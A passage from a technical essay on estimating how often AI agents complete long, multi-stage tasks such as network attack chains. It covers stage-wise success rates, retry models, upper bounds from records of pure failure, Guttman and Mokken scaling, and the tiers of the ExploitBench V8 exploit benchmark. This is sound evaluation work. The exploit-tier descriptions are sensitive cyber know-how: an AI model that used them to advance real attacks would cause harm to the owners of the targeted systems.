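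A residual near zero means the two rates are nearly equal, and a negative one means the agent did better than predicted. In the earlier test on ten tasks, the products averaged 0.44 and the agents gave the correct final answer in 58% of full runs, so the residual of the averages is about −0.28.

The residual is hard to measure when success is rare. If evaluators make mᵢ runs at stage i, where the success rate is qᵢ, and m₀ full runs, Peng and colleagues approximate its variance as

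Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P observed)/(m₀ P observed)

With 100 runs at each of the four repairs and 100 full runs, the stage runs contribute 0.01 to the variance of the residual and the full runs contribute 0.09. The standard error is about 0.32, so a 95% interval for the residual is roughly 0.8 to 2.0, and the prediction could be anywhere from about two to about eight times the true rate. The residual has no finite value for a task that the agent never completes, so evaluators can use it to check the method on tasks that agents sometimes finish, but not directly on the tasks for which they most need a prediction.

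### Finding the stage where the gap appears

Evaluators can split the residual by stage if every run follows the same path. Let qᵢ be the success rate at stage i from its checkpoint, and let rᵢ be the success rate at that stage among full runs that reach it. The predicted rate is the product of the qᵢ and the observed rate is the product of the rᵢ, so the residual is the sum of ln(qᵢ/rᵢ) over the stages.

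Peng and colleagues illustrate the split with the invented values 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs. The success rates in the third column follow from those values.

| Repair | Rate from checkpoint | Rate in full runs | Contribution to residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.1 |

The largest gap is at the third repair, so that is a sensible place to investigate first, though the cause may lie earlier. The agent could have introduced a fault during the first repair that no test detected until the third, just as the wrong December figure in the rainfall table would show up only when the agent calculated the averages. The later rates also come from few runs, since at these rates only about 14 of 100 full runs would reach the fourth repair.

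Having a language model read the records of failed runs may not reveal the cause either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected 2,620 runs in which people had marked the first mistake, and none of the six strong models it tested could find those mistakes reliably.

A more direct approach is to change one thing and repeat the runs. Evaluators could replace the agent's table with a correct copy just before the averaging stage, or clear the agent's history instead. If only replacing the table restores the success rate, the table is the likely cause. Peng and colleagues add that each change needs its own prediction, because a new history or a repaired table also changes what the stage tests should measure.

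Without such an experiment, a correlation can be misleading. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software tasks in which agents sometimes shortened their history to save space. None of the 71 runs in which agents did this succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. The shortening may have caused failures, but agents that were already struggling may also have produced longer histories that needed shortening.

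### Two benchmarks of continuing software work

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most useful comparisons so far between prepared states and states agents reach themselves. It groups 304 real software bugs into 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long, in which later fixes affect some of the same code as earlier ones. In one condition, the correct code was restored before each bug. In the other, the agent continued with the code it had left after the previous bug. Seven models attempted the chains with three ways of managing their history, giving 21 combinations.

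On average, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own code. The rate fell in all 21 combinations. When the earlier code was correct, success rose slightly along the chain, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves. The table gives the averages for the seven models when they summarised their history as it grew.

| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | Whole chain |
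|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.0% | 66.0% | 68.4% | 22.0% |
| The agent's own | 60.0% | 35.4% | 20.6% | 18.7% |

These results show that a product of averages can be badly wrong. Multiplying the first three figures in the top row gives about 26%, but agents fixed every bug in only 22.0% of the chains. This is probably partly because, as discussed earlier, the hardest bug comes first in some chains and last in others. The bottom row gives about 4%, less than a quarter of the observed 18.7%. The main problem here is that the averages include attempts at the third bug by agents that had already failed the first or second, so they are not conditional success rates.

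The whole-chain figures are more relevant to a forecast. Across all 21 combinations, agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started from correct code and in 17.0% when they started from their own code. With correct code, a chain counts as solved when the agent fixes each of its bugs in separate runs. The 20.0% can serve as a prediction because it combines results within each chain before averaging, although Peng and colleagues point out that the study did not combine stage results into a prediction. The horizon residual is then ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16, which is small compared with the fall from 58.9% to 36.5%.

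The two comparisons differ because an agent that completes a chain has, by definition, fixed every earlier bug, so its code is likely to be close to the correct code. Agents seem to do worse on later bugs mostly after missing an earlier one, when the chain has already failed. This fits the table, where agents fixed the third bug in 20.6% of chains and completed the whole chain in 18.7%, which means they rarely fixed the third bug after missing an earlier one. These chains have only three bugs, though, and the gap between the predicted and observed rates could grow over a longer task. If the same gap recurred every three stages, the prediction for a chain of 12 would be nearly twice the observed rate.

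To find the cause, Jin and colleagues let agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next. This made almost no difference, with an average of 36.9%, so the damage was mainly in the code. They also examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of these, the same agent had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. When they could trace such a failure to one file, the agent had usually left out a necessary change earlier, and it had changed too much in only about one case in ten. Some of the 318 may be due to chance, since an agent that fixes a bug half the time can easily pass one attempt and fail another.

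*SWE-Milestone* reports a much larger gap over longer projects. It divides the development of seven software projects into 98 milestones, with 9 to 23 per project. Agents scored more than 80% when they started each milestone from the correct code, but the best score was 38.03% when they had to build on their own work. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents kept adding new features throughout, but they also kept breaking existing ones.

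The 80% and 38% figures are scores that combine two shares for each milestone, not success rates for whole projects. *Recall* is the share of required tests that the agent fixed, and *precision* is roughly the share of its changes to test results that were improvements. Suppose an agent fixes eight of ten required tests and breaks eight others that used to pass. Its recall is 0.80, its precision is about 0.53 and its score is about 0.64, but it has not completed the milestone. Under a stricter measure that requires every relevant test to pass, the best agent completed 13.37% of milestones when building on its own work.

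If each milestone had a true success rate of 80% and every milestone had to succeed, the predicted success rate would be about 13% for a project with 9 milestones and 0.6% for one with 23. *SWE-Milestone* shows that the starting state matters a great deal, but it doesn't test any of the three baselines, because nobody has yet made this calculation with measured success rates.

### From software projects to attack chains

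Neither benchmark stops when an agent fails a stage. The agent moves on to the next bug or milestone and builds on the failed work, which lowers the average score for later stages. In an attack chain, an agent that never gets into the first machine cannot attempt the stages inside the network. The large falls in average scores therefore probably overstate the problem for attack chains, and the smaller fall in whole-chain success is a closer comparison.

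There are also reasons to expect more trouble in a network. Software agents usually have the relevant code in one place and can run tests as they go, while an agent in a network may get little feedback until it reaches its objective. It also has to remember what it found in earlier stages, and a prepared state may supply that information in a tidy form. The closest cyber evidence is the PentestEval experiment described earlier, in which giving GPT-4o experts' intermediate answers more than doubled its success rate. That experiment used an old model and a fixed pipeline, so it shows that clean inputs can matter but is weak evidence of how much they would help a current agent. A direct test would compare runs from prepared states with full runs by the same agent in the same network.

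### When stage results can be expected to predict the whole

Peng and colleagues set out a procedure for such comparisons, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state the assumptions behind their own upper limit on an agent's success. Together they give fairly specific conditions for trusting a product of stage results:

1. Every successful run passes the same stages in the same order. If agents can skip a stage, take another route or go back to repair a failure, the evaluators need a model that includes those possibilities.
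2. The prepared states fit together and resemble the states that agents reach. For an upper limit, the resemblance can be looser, but the measured rate must cap the agent's chance at each stage after every possible history. A cap on the average is too weak, because shared causes can make an agent succeed at several stages together.
3. The agent is the same in both kinds of run, with the same model, instructions, tools and memory. The visible history, the information about the goal and the budget also match, or the evaluators report how they differ.
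4. Evaluators combine the rates within each task before averaging over tasks, and they make the prediction before they see the full runs.
5. The checks at each stage are accurate. Four checks that each reject 5% of correct work would lower the product by about 19%, while a full run judged only by its final result would lose 5%.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. It helps to start tests of later stages from states the agent reached in its own successful runs of earlier stages, as in the test on ten tasks, but evaluators need enough of those successes to sample from. When an agent hardly ever passes an early stage, evaluators have to build the later states themselves. The prediction then depends on how closely those states resemble the ones the agent would reach, which evaluators can't check.

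Peng and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with other reasonable checkpoints and divisions of the task to see how much these choices affect the result. If some versions predict more success than the agent achieves in full runs and others predict less, evaluators should report the whole range and draw no conclusion about whether the full task is harder than its parts.

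## Retries, saved progress and records of pure failure

Sometimes an agent fails at every stage, even when it starts from prepared states. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a task called "Implement paper", which they had divided into four milestones. They started each model ten times at the beginning of each milestone, and each model failed all 40 runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no successes a *clean sheet* and work out what it implies about an agent that can keep trying.

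From this record, Phuong and colleagues put the upper limit on the chance of completing the task in a single trial, from start to finish, at less than 1 in 2,700. An attacker might let an agent try hundreds of times, and each try would raise the chance of at least one success. The size of that increase depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

### What a failure costs

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a *campaign*, in which an agent works through a fixed series of stages and may try again after a failure. An *attempt* is one try at one stage, and B is the number of attempts the agent may make. They compare two extreme rules. Under *full reset*, every failure sends the agent back to the first stage. Under *full retention*, the agent keeps every stage it has passed, so a failure uses up only that attempt.

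Suppose there are k stages and the agent passes each with probability p. Under full reset it needs k successes in a row. That run could begin at any of B − k + 1 points in the campaign and has probability pᵏ each time, so the chance of finishing is roughly

B × pᵏ

Under full retention the successes can be spread out. Any k successes among the B attempts are enough, and there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed. The chance of finishing is then roughly

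(Bp)ᵏ / k!

Both formulas are limits for a large number of attempts and a small success rate. The first also requires Bpᵏ to approach zero, so finishing the task remains unlikely. The second requires Bp to approach zero, which is much stricter because even one success in the whole campaign is then unlikely.

With four stages, a 0.1% success rate at each stage and 100 attempts per campaign, the agent finishes about once in ten billion campaigns under full reset. Under full retention it finishes about four times in a million, or about 40,000 times as often. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of finishing under full reset and multiplies it by 16 under full retention.

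The second formula quickly becomes inaccurate outside its limit. If the success rate is 10% and the agent has 40 attempts, the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.7. The true chance of at least four successes is about 58%. The full-reset formula is still reasonably accurate here, giving 0.4% when the true figure is about 0.33%. So for an agent with the same skill at every stage, keeping its progress can raise the chance of success from about 0.33% to about 58%.

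### Save points between the extremes

In many tasks, a failure erases only some of the agent's progress. If the rainfall agent fails while writing its report, it might lose its averages but still have the repaired table on disk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe this with save points that divide the task into segments. A failure sends the agent back to the start of its current segment, so it has to get through each segment without a failure, which is much harder for long segments than for short ones.

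For example, suppose a task has a three-stage segment and a single-stage segment, and the agent has a 1% success rate at each stage. It needs about 100 attempts on average to pass the single stage and about a million to pass the other three in a row. With 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly pass the single stage but has only about a 1% chance of passing the three-stage segment. Tests of the single stage are mostly wasted, because the agent would pass it even with a very low success rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the risk to be ruled out becomes very small, the most efficient plan divides the tests equally among the stages of segments that the agent will still rarely complete. The other stages get almost none, except when a segment is changing from rarely completed to nearly always completed.

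The number of tests needed also depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Suppose evaluators want to show with 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-stage task in a million attempts. They would need about 1,200 failures and no successes if every failure sends the agent back to the start (full reset), but about 16 million failures and no successes if the agent keeps all its progress (full retention). Prepared-state tests of agents that keep their progress can therefore realistically support claims only about fairly short campaigns.

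### What forty failures support

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to the "Implement paper" record to find how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. This confidence level means that if the true risk were above 1%, evaluators following the procedure would wrongly accept the agent as safe at most 2.5% of the time. They must fix the number of tests in advance, and if the agent succeeds even once, they can no longer use this procedure to justify any number of attempts.

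An agent that fails all 40 tests could still have success rates well above zero. With an 8.8% success rate at each stage, it would fail all 40 about 2.5% of the time, and its chance of four successes in a row would be about 6 in 100,000. Other combinations of rates would make 40 failures just as likely, but the chance of four successes in a row is highest when the rates are equal.

Under full reset, a run of four successes can begin at B − 3 points. Multiplying B − 3 by 6 in 100,000 gives at most 1% if B is 169 or less. The safe limit is slightly higher, because an agent that passes one or two stages before failing has used up several attempts. A computer-assisted proof covering every combination of rates that fits the record raised the limit to 185. The limit cannot be 186, because equal rates of 8.8% also fit the record and would give a risk just over 1%.

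If the agent keeps all its progress after a failure, the record covers only 10 attempts. At a success rate of 8.8% per stage, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The agent needs four successes to complete the task, so the record allows for only six failures.

These limits count attempts at single stages. A *complete trial* starts at the first stage and ends when the agent fails or finishes, so a trial that ends at the third stage contains three attempts. The rainfall agent's 100 full runs were 100 complete trials but 255 attempts. The "Implement paper" record covers 166 complete trials under full reset, so reading the limit of 169 attempts as 169 trials would go beyond the evidence.

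The two numbers are close here only because an agent with an 8.8% success rate usually fails at the first stage, so its average trial takes about 1.1 attempts. An agent that easily passes the first three stages and gets stuck on the fourth would use almost four attempts per trial.

The limits also depend heavily on the size of the record and the number of stages. The full-reset figures below come from the analytic method.

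| Stages | Failures at each stage | Allowed risk | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10% | 1,663 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the tests from 10 to 20 per stage multiplies the full-reset limit by about 14 but doesn't quite double the full-retention limit. The last two rows are a reason for caution, because an evaluator could get a very reassuring number just by dividing the same task more finely. With ten failures at each stage, going from three stages to six takes only 30 more tests but raises the full-reset limit from 8 attempts to more than 200,000. The calculation treats each extra stage as a further obstacle, which is harder to believe as the stages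 get smaller and more alike.

### The assumption behind the limits

All these limits rely on the transport assumption, which prepared-state tests do not check. In a campaign, the assumption has to hold on every new attempt, regardless of what the agent remembers, how it has changed its tactics or what help a person has given it.

The assumption can fail if an agent learns between attempts. The model allows an agent to remember and adapt, provided that its chance of success never rises above the measured rate. But evaluators normally start every test afresh, whereas an agent on its eleventh try may have notes from the first ten. Suppose the rainfall agent keeps failing to repair the table because the dates are in an unusual format. If it works this out after three failures, it may succeed on the fourth try and every later one. The agent would fail all ten tests if each began with an empty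 memory, and evaluators would not see that it could succeed after repeated tries.

The assumption can also fail if the agent can use more tokens per attempt in the campaign than in the tests. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens an agent could use on each task. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed as many as 50 million. No model finished a longer exercise, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million.

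If an agent fails every attempt on a small token budget, the tests may therefore simply have ended too early. Those failures would not set an upper limit on the success rate of an agent with 20 times as many tokens per attempt. AISI also notes that the same amount of computing can go into one long run or several shorter ones. An agent may try a stage many times within one long run, so evaluators who count that run as a single attempt could greatly underestimate the size of the campaign.

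### When stages share a hidden cause

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of why a cap on the agent's average chance of success at each stage is not enough. Suppose a hidden condition holds in a share r of campaigns. Every attempt succeeds when the condition holds and fails when it doesn't. For the rainfall agent, the condition might be that the folder is in a format the agent can read.

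If evaluators start each test in a fresh campaign, they find a success rate of r at each of the two stages. Treating the stages as independent, they would predict that the agent passes both with probability r². The true probability is r, because an agent that has passed the first stage is certain to pass the second. With r = 0.1, the agent passes both 10% of the time instead of the predicted 1%. The average rates are correct, but the transport assumption fails because the average rate for the second stage doesn't apply to an agent that has passed the first.

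The same kind of cause could completely undo the "Implement paper" result. If r were 8.8%, forty fresh tests would still all fail about 2.5% of the time, so the record fits this case as well as it fits four unrelated rates of 8.8%. But the agent would now finish all four stages in 8.8% of campaigns with only four attempts, the fewest possible, so it would exceed the 1% limit under either rule.

Reliability engineers face the reverse of this problem when they use test records without failures to put an upper limit on the chance that a system fails. They often test the components separately because the whole system may not be available at once. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) studies how best to divide such tests among the components. A backup system fails only if all its components fail together, just as an agent completes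 a chain only if it succeeds at every stage. If the components can fail for a common reason, testing them one by one gives no better limit than testing the whole system the same number of times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues get their much lower figures by assuming that no such common cause can push the agent's chance above the measured rate.

A shared cause has the opposite effect on repeated trials of the whole task. In the example with r = 0.1, suppose the agent makes two complete trials under the same hidden condition. If the trials were independent, it would have a 19% chance of at least one success, but here the chance stays at 10% because the second trial always ends like the first. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a 2026 paper on the reliability of AI agents, proves that when trials share a hidden condition that affects success, the chance that all of them succeed is higher than independence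 predicts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is lower. To check for a shared cause, the paper suggests comparing how often every trial in a group succeeds with the rate independence predicts. This check needs some successes, so it cannot reveal a shared cause when every trial has failed.

Repeated trials can be far from independent when tasks differ in difficulty, as data from coding agents show. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each made eight attempts at each of 280 chains of 20 software requests. Each attempt covered a whole chain, so it corresponds to a complete trial. The models' average success rates per attempt ranged from 39% to 67%. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, a model would complete about 98% of the chains at least once in eight attempts. The models actually completed between 60% and 84% at least once. Retrying raised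 every model's completion rate by 12 to 30 percentage points over its first attempt, but all ten models failed the same 19 chains on every attempt.

Much of this gap probably arises because some chains are far harder than others, so it isn't evidence that attempts at a single chain influence each other. It still means that evaluators shouldn't use an average success rate across many tasks to predict the effect of retries on one of them. Models also tended to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, every model failed the same 44 chains. If the models had failed independently, each at its own rate, the expected number would have been 0.2. After one model fails a task, a second model's failure may therefore add little evidence that a third would fail too.

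### Skipped stages and other routes

The campaign model also requires the agent to pass every stage in order. If the agent can skip a stage or reach the goal by another route, its chance of finishing may be higher than any of the limits above, even if the measured rates are right. The milestone method underestimated success for the same reason in the tests by Højmark and colleagues. The problem is especially serious for a record of pure failure, because the evaluators have no successful run that might show them a route they had missed, and forty failures along one route are no evidence about an untested one.

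Evaluators also have to decide which reset rule fits the real campaign. Full reset, where nothing from a failed try survives, is hard to defend for an attack on a network. An agent that loses access to a machine may have to get in again, but it can still remember which machines exist and what it tried on them. If some of its access also survives, the true rule is closer to full retention. In that case, 10 attempts is a more cautious reading of the "Implement paper" record than 169, though it still depends on the transport assumption and on there being no other route.

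## Ordering steps from easy to hard: Guttman scales

The calculations so far give each stage its own success rate and don't account for any pattern in which stages an agent can pass. Sometimes, passing a hard test means that someone can almost certainly pass the easier ones. A high jumper who clears 1.80 metres can almost certainly clear 1.60, so we can infer the results at lower heights from the greatest height cleared. If the stages of an attack worked like this, evaluators could test an agent on the hardest stages it might manage and infer its other results.

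The sociologist Louis Guttman described such patterns in a 1944 paper, *A Basis for Scaling Qualitative Data*, and developed the method in a 1950 book chapter. He was mainly interested in attitude surveys, but the idea also applies to tests. In a *Guttman scale*, the items are ordered from easy to hard, and anyone who passes one item also passes every easier one.

### What a total score can reveal

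Suppose five agents attempt the four parts of the rainfall task separately, starting fresh each time with everything they need. In the table, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure, and the parts are ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Agent | Write the report | Find the file | Repair the table | Calculate the averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
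| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who knows the order can reconstruct a row from its total. Agent C scored 2, so it must have written the report and found the file. Four pass-or-fail items can produce 16 rows, but only five fit this order.

Guttman called such a chart a *scalogram*. He gave passes and failures separate columns, so a perfect scale formed a parallelogram, according to *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), a note that quotes the 1944 paper. Later researchers used one column per item, which produces the triangle above. Guttman showed that yes-or-no items form this pattern exactly when a single underlying quantity determines all the answers.

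Real results are rarely so tidy. Suppose agents D and E had done differently:

| Agent | Write the report | Find the file | Repair the table | Calculate the averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

D and E now have the same total but passed different items, and neither passed the one that a total of 1 predicts. The *coefficient of reproducibility* measures how much of the table the totals can still reconstruct:

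reproducibility = 1 − errors / all responses

Researchers usually require a coefficient of at least 0.90. Errors can be counted by comparing each row with the row its total predicts. D's total predicts a pass on the report and a failure on the averages, but D did the reverse, so the row contains two errors. E's row also contains two, which gives a coefficient of 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Errors can also be counted as the fewest entries that would have to change to make the scale perfect. Changing D's and E's single passes to failures would do this, so there are two errors and the coefficient is 0.90. Whether this table meets the threshold therefore depends on the counting rule, and a reported coefficient means little unless the rule is reported too.

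### Why reproducibility can look too good

If 95% of agents pass an item, someone who always guesses "pass" is right 95% of the time without using a scale. Items that nearly every agent fails are just as easy to guess. A test made up of such items gets a high coefficient even when the items are unrelated.

For example, suppose 95% of agents pass each of two easy items, 5% pass each of two hard ones, and success on one item is unrelated to success on the others. If errors are counted against the pattern that each agent's total score predicts, the expected reproducibility is about 0.95. With four unrelated items that half the agents pass, it is about 0.63. The first test exceeds the threshold even though neither test contains a real scale.

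The psychologist Jane Loevinger's coefficient *H*, from the 1940s, corrects for this by comparing the errors with the number that unrelated items would produce. Here an error is a pair of results in which an agent passes the harder item and fails the easier one. If N agents take the test, unrelated items would produce N × p(hard) × (1 − p(easy)) errors on average, where each p is the share of agents that pass. Then

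H = 1 − observed errors / expected errors

For a whole test, both counts are totals over all pairs of items. A perfect scale has an H of 1, and unrelated items have an H of about 0, however easy or hard they are. The second table has five errors across its six pairs of items, and unrelated items with the same pass rates would produce 6.0. Its H is therefore about 0.17, compared with a reproducibility of 0.80 or 0.90.

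In 1971 Robert Mokken built a probabilistic version of Guttman's method around H. In Guttman's model, an agent whose ability is below an item's difficulty always fails it, and an agent whose ability is above it always passes. Mokken required only that the chance of passing never falls as ability rises. A stricter form of his model also requires that the curves plotting each item's chance of passing against ability do not cross, so if one item is easier than another for weak agents, it is also easier for strong ones. Evaluators who want one order of difficulty for all agents need this stricter form, and a high H alone does not show that the data fit it.

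Users of Mokken's method commonly require an H of at least 0.30 for each item. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) applies this rule to a questionnaire about people's reliance on language models and reports values from 0.42 to 0.64.

H also depends on who takes the test. Suppose evaluators test one agent 100 times on finding the file and 100 times on calculating the averages, and treat each pair of runs as a separate test-taker. The agent passes 80% of the file runs and 25% of the averages runs, so calculating the averages is clearly harder. But H comes out near zero because the two runs in each pair are independent. The method needs test-takers of different ability, preferably hundreds of them, and an evaluation of AI agents may include only about ten models.

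### Why full runs always seem to fit

The 100 full runs of the rainfall agent form a perfect Guttman scale, because every run that passed a stage had also passed all the earlier ones. Reproducibility and H both equal 1.

This result is not evidence about skill. Any test with fixed, sequential stages would produce the same pattern, because an agent that fails one stage never gets to attempt the next. The scale also ranks report writing as the hardest item, although the agent usually succeeded at it when it reached that stage.

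Later stages in the chain are not necessarily harder. In *ChainSWE*, for example, agents that started each bug from correct code did best on the last bug.

Errors can appear in a full run if the agent takes a different route. In the earlier example, eight more runs succeeded by using a ready-made summary, without repairing the table or calculating the averages. With the stages in chain order, these runs add 16 errors among 400 entries, and reproducibility is still 0.96. The coefficient is this high even though 8 of the 20 successful runs skipped two of the four stages, so a high coefficient does not guarantee that the milestones cover every route.

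### What fresh starts can show

Evaluators can learn about the order of difficulty of the stages by starting the agent afresh at each one, whether or not it passed the one before. They can then see if an agent fails an early stage but passes a later one. Something similar happened in the *Cybench* run described earlier, where GPT-4o failed one question but answered the later ones.

A single violation of this kind may be due to chance. An agent that passes an easy stage 80% of the time and a hard one 25% of the time will fail the easy one and pass the hard one in 5% of paired attempts. Repeated runs at each stage can rule out chance.

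The check itself may also be wrong. If a script rejects correctly repaired tables because of their format, strong agents will seem to fail an easy stage. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) uses this kind of misfit to find faulty questions in AI benchmarks. It compares ways of ranking questions by how suspect they look, including Mokken's H for single items and a new coefficient, on three sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions where reviewers had already identified the bad ones. The new coefficient was consistently among the best at ranking bad questions ahead of good ones. In a staged test, it therefore makes sense to inspect the checker before concluding that an agent has an unusual mix of skills.

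If the violation survives both checks, the two stages probably need different skills, and no single order will describe every agent.

### An order is not a probability

Even a perfect Guttman scale can't predict how often an agent will complete the chain, because it only ranks the stages by difficulty. Suppose one agent passes four stages at rates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and another passes them at 90%, 50%, 10% and 1%. The order of difficulty is the same for both, but if each rate is conditional on passing the earlier stages, the first agent completes the chain in about 30% of runs and the second in about one run in 2,200.

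A scale does affect how results for a group of agents combine. In the first table above, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the agents passed the four parts. Multiplying these gives about 4%, but one agent in five passed all four, because the agent that passed the hardest part also passed the others. On a perfect scale, the share of agents that pass every item equals the share that pass the hardest one. This is another reason not to multiply averages, though this equality still applies only to separate tests.

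Separate tests can also become too easy to rank the best agents. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 report from Irregular, a company that tests AI security, describes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol as already strong on many separate challenges. On long scenarios, however, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 27%.

### ExploitBench as a ladder

Evaluators of cyber agents already use ladders of this kind. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets in turning a known software flaw into control of a program. It contains 41 bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each bug, automatic checks award up to 16 *flags* in five tiers. In order, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining limited control inside V8's protected memory, gaining control beyond it, and redirecting the program or running code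 of the agent's choosing.

Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns per bug. The table covers five of the nine models and gives, for each tier, the number of bugs on which at least one run earned a flag in that tier.

| Model | Reach the code | Trigger the bug | Control inside | Control beyond | Redirect or run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
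| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts never rise from left to right, as expected if the flags form a ladder. But they are totals over all bugs, and totals can fall steadily even if an agent sometimes earns a higher flag without the lower ones. Checking for that requires the results for each bug and run. Lee and Brumley do not report reproducibility, H or any similar test.

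They describe the tiers as "ordered by impact", meaning what each capability would allow an attacker to do, and do not claim to have ordered them by difficulty. They also write that each tier strictly enables the next, but their instructions to the agents call the capabilities independent and explain that a higher tier doesn't require every lower one. In one run they describe in detail, Mythos Preview gained limited control inside the engine before it earned the flag for a crash, which belongs to the tier below. This shows that agents can reach a higher tier before a lower one, but it is not a Guttman error because the run ended with both.

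The most successful runs fit the Guttman scale automatically because of how they are scored. A run ends when the agent executes its own code. The benchmark then credits all 16 flags, including any it never verified separately (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026, *Stopping Is Not the Limit*). A fair test of the order would have to use the flags recorded before that credit.

Lee and Brumley report how often agents advance from one tier to the next, but one of these figures is misleading. They put Mythos Preview's rate of getting from control inside the engine to control beyond it at essentially 100%, but only for the 21 bugs where it had already gained control beyond the engine. If those 21 are among the 35 bugs where it gained control inside, the rate is 60%. It then completed the last step on 18 of the 21, or 86%, so for the bugs where it got that far, the last step was apparently easier than the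 one before.

The order has not been tested, which matters because people summarise the results as if it held. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest tier each model reached, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the average share of flags. Knowing that an agent has eight flags on a bug tells us that it has the eight lowest only if the ladder is cumulative. Of the 65,536 possible combinations of 16 flags, only 17 fit a given order.

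Flags also accumulate over a run, so an agent can earn them with separate programs that never work together. Lee and Brumley allow this deliberately, so that agents can develop capabilities separately before combining them. In one run, GPT-5.5 earned 15 of the 16 flags without completing the attack. It missed the last flag, which requires the agent to run its own code.

No published Guttman or Mokken analysis appears to cover an AI agent's attack chain, on ExploitBench or elsewhere. Lee and Brumley have released the transcripts for the public models, so such an analysis is possible. Reproducibility would be a poor measure because almost every model reaches the faulty code and almost none reaches the top two tiers. For the eight public models, guessing "pass" for the first tier and "fail" for the other four would be right about 88% of the time, without using any information about order. H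 would be more informative, though there are only eight models and many of the bugs are similar.

Results from newer models may not help show which steps are harder, because a model that passes every step is consistent with any order of difficulty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the older bugs in training, so it also built a test from 20 more recent ones, where any failures would again give evidence about the order.

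A single ordering from easy to hard may not fit the skills being tested. The fourth tier, for instance, has separate flags for locating three different regions of memory, and nothing in the benchmark suggests that an agent must master one before another. A partial order, which ranks some skills and leaves others unranked, would describe these skills better.

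## Skills with prerequisites: knowledge space theory

An agent has to be able to read a table before it can repair a damaged one or calculate an average. But it may be able to do either of those two tasks without being able to do the other. A Guttman scale still has to rank one above the other. Knowledge space theory, which Doignon and Falmagne (1985) introduced for testing students, can leave them unranked.

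*Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) describes a way of assessing students that reports the exact set of problem types each student has mastered. Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed it because they were dissatisfied with tests that reduce a student's knowledge to a number. Two students with the same score on the SAT, an American college admission test, may be able to solve quite different problems.

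### From prerequisites to knowledge states

The theory starts with a *domain*, the set of items that a test could cover. Suppose the domain has four items, and evaluators test an agent on each one separately:

- Read: find a value in a table.
- Repair: correct the damaged entries in a table.
- Average: calculate monthly averages.
- Review: find the mistakes in somebody else's repairs and averages.

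The *prerequisite relation* is a partial order that specifies which items an agent must master before others. Here Read comes before Repair and Average, which both come before Review. The relation doesn't order Repair and Average, so an agent can master either one first.

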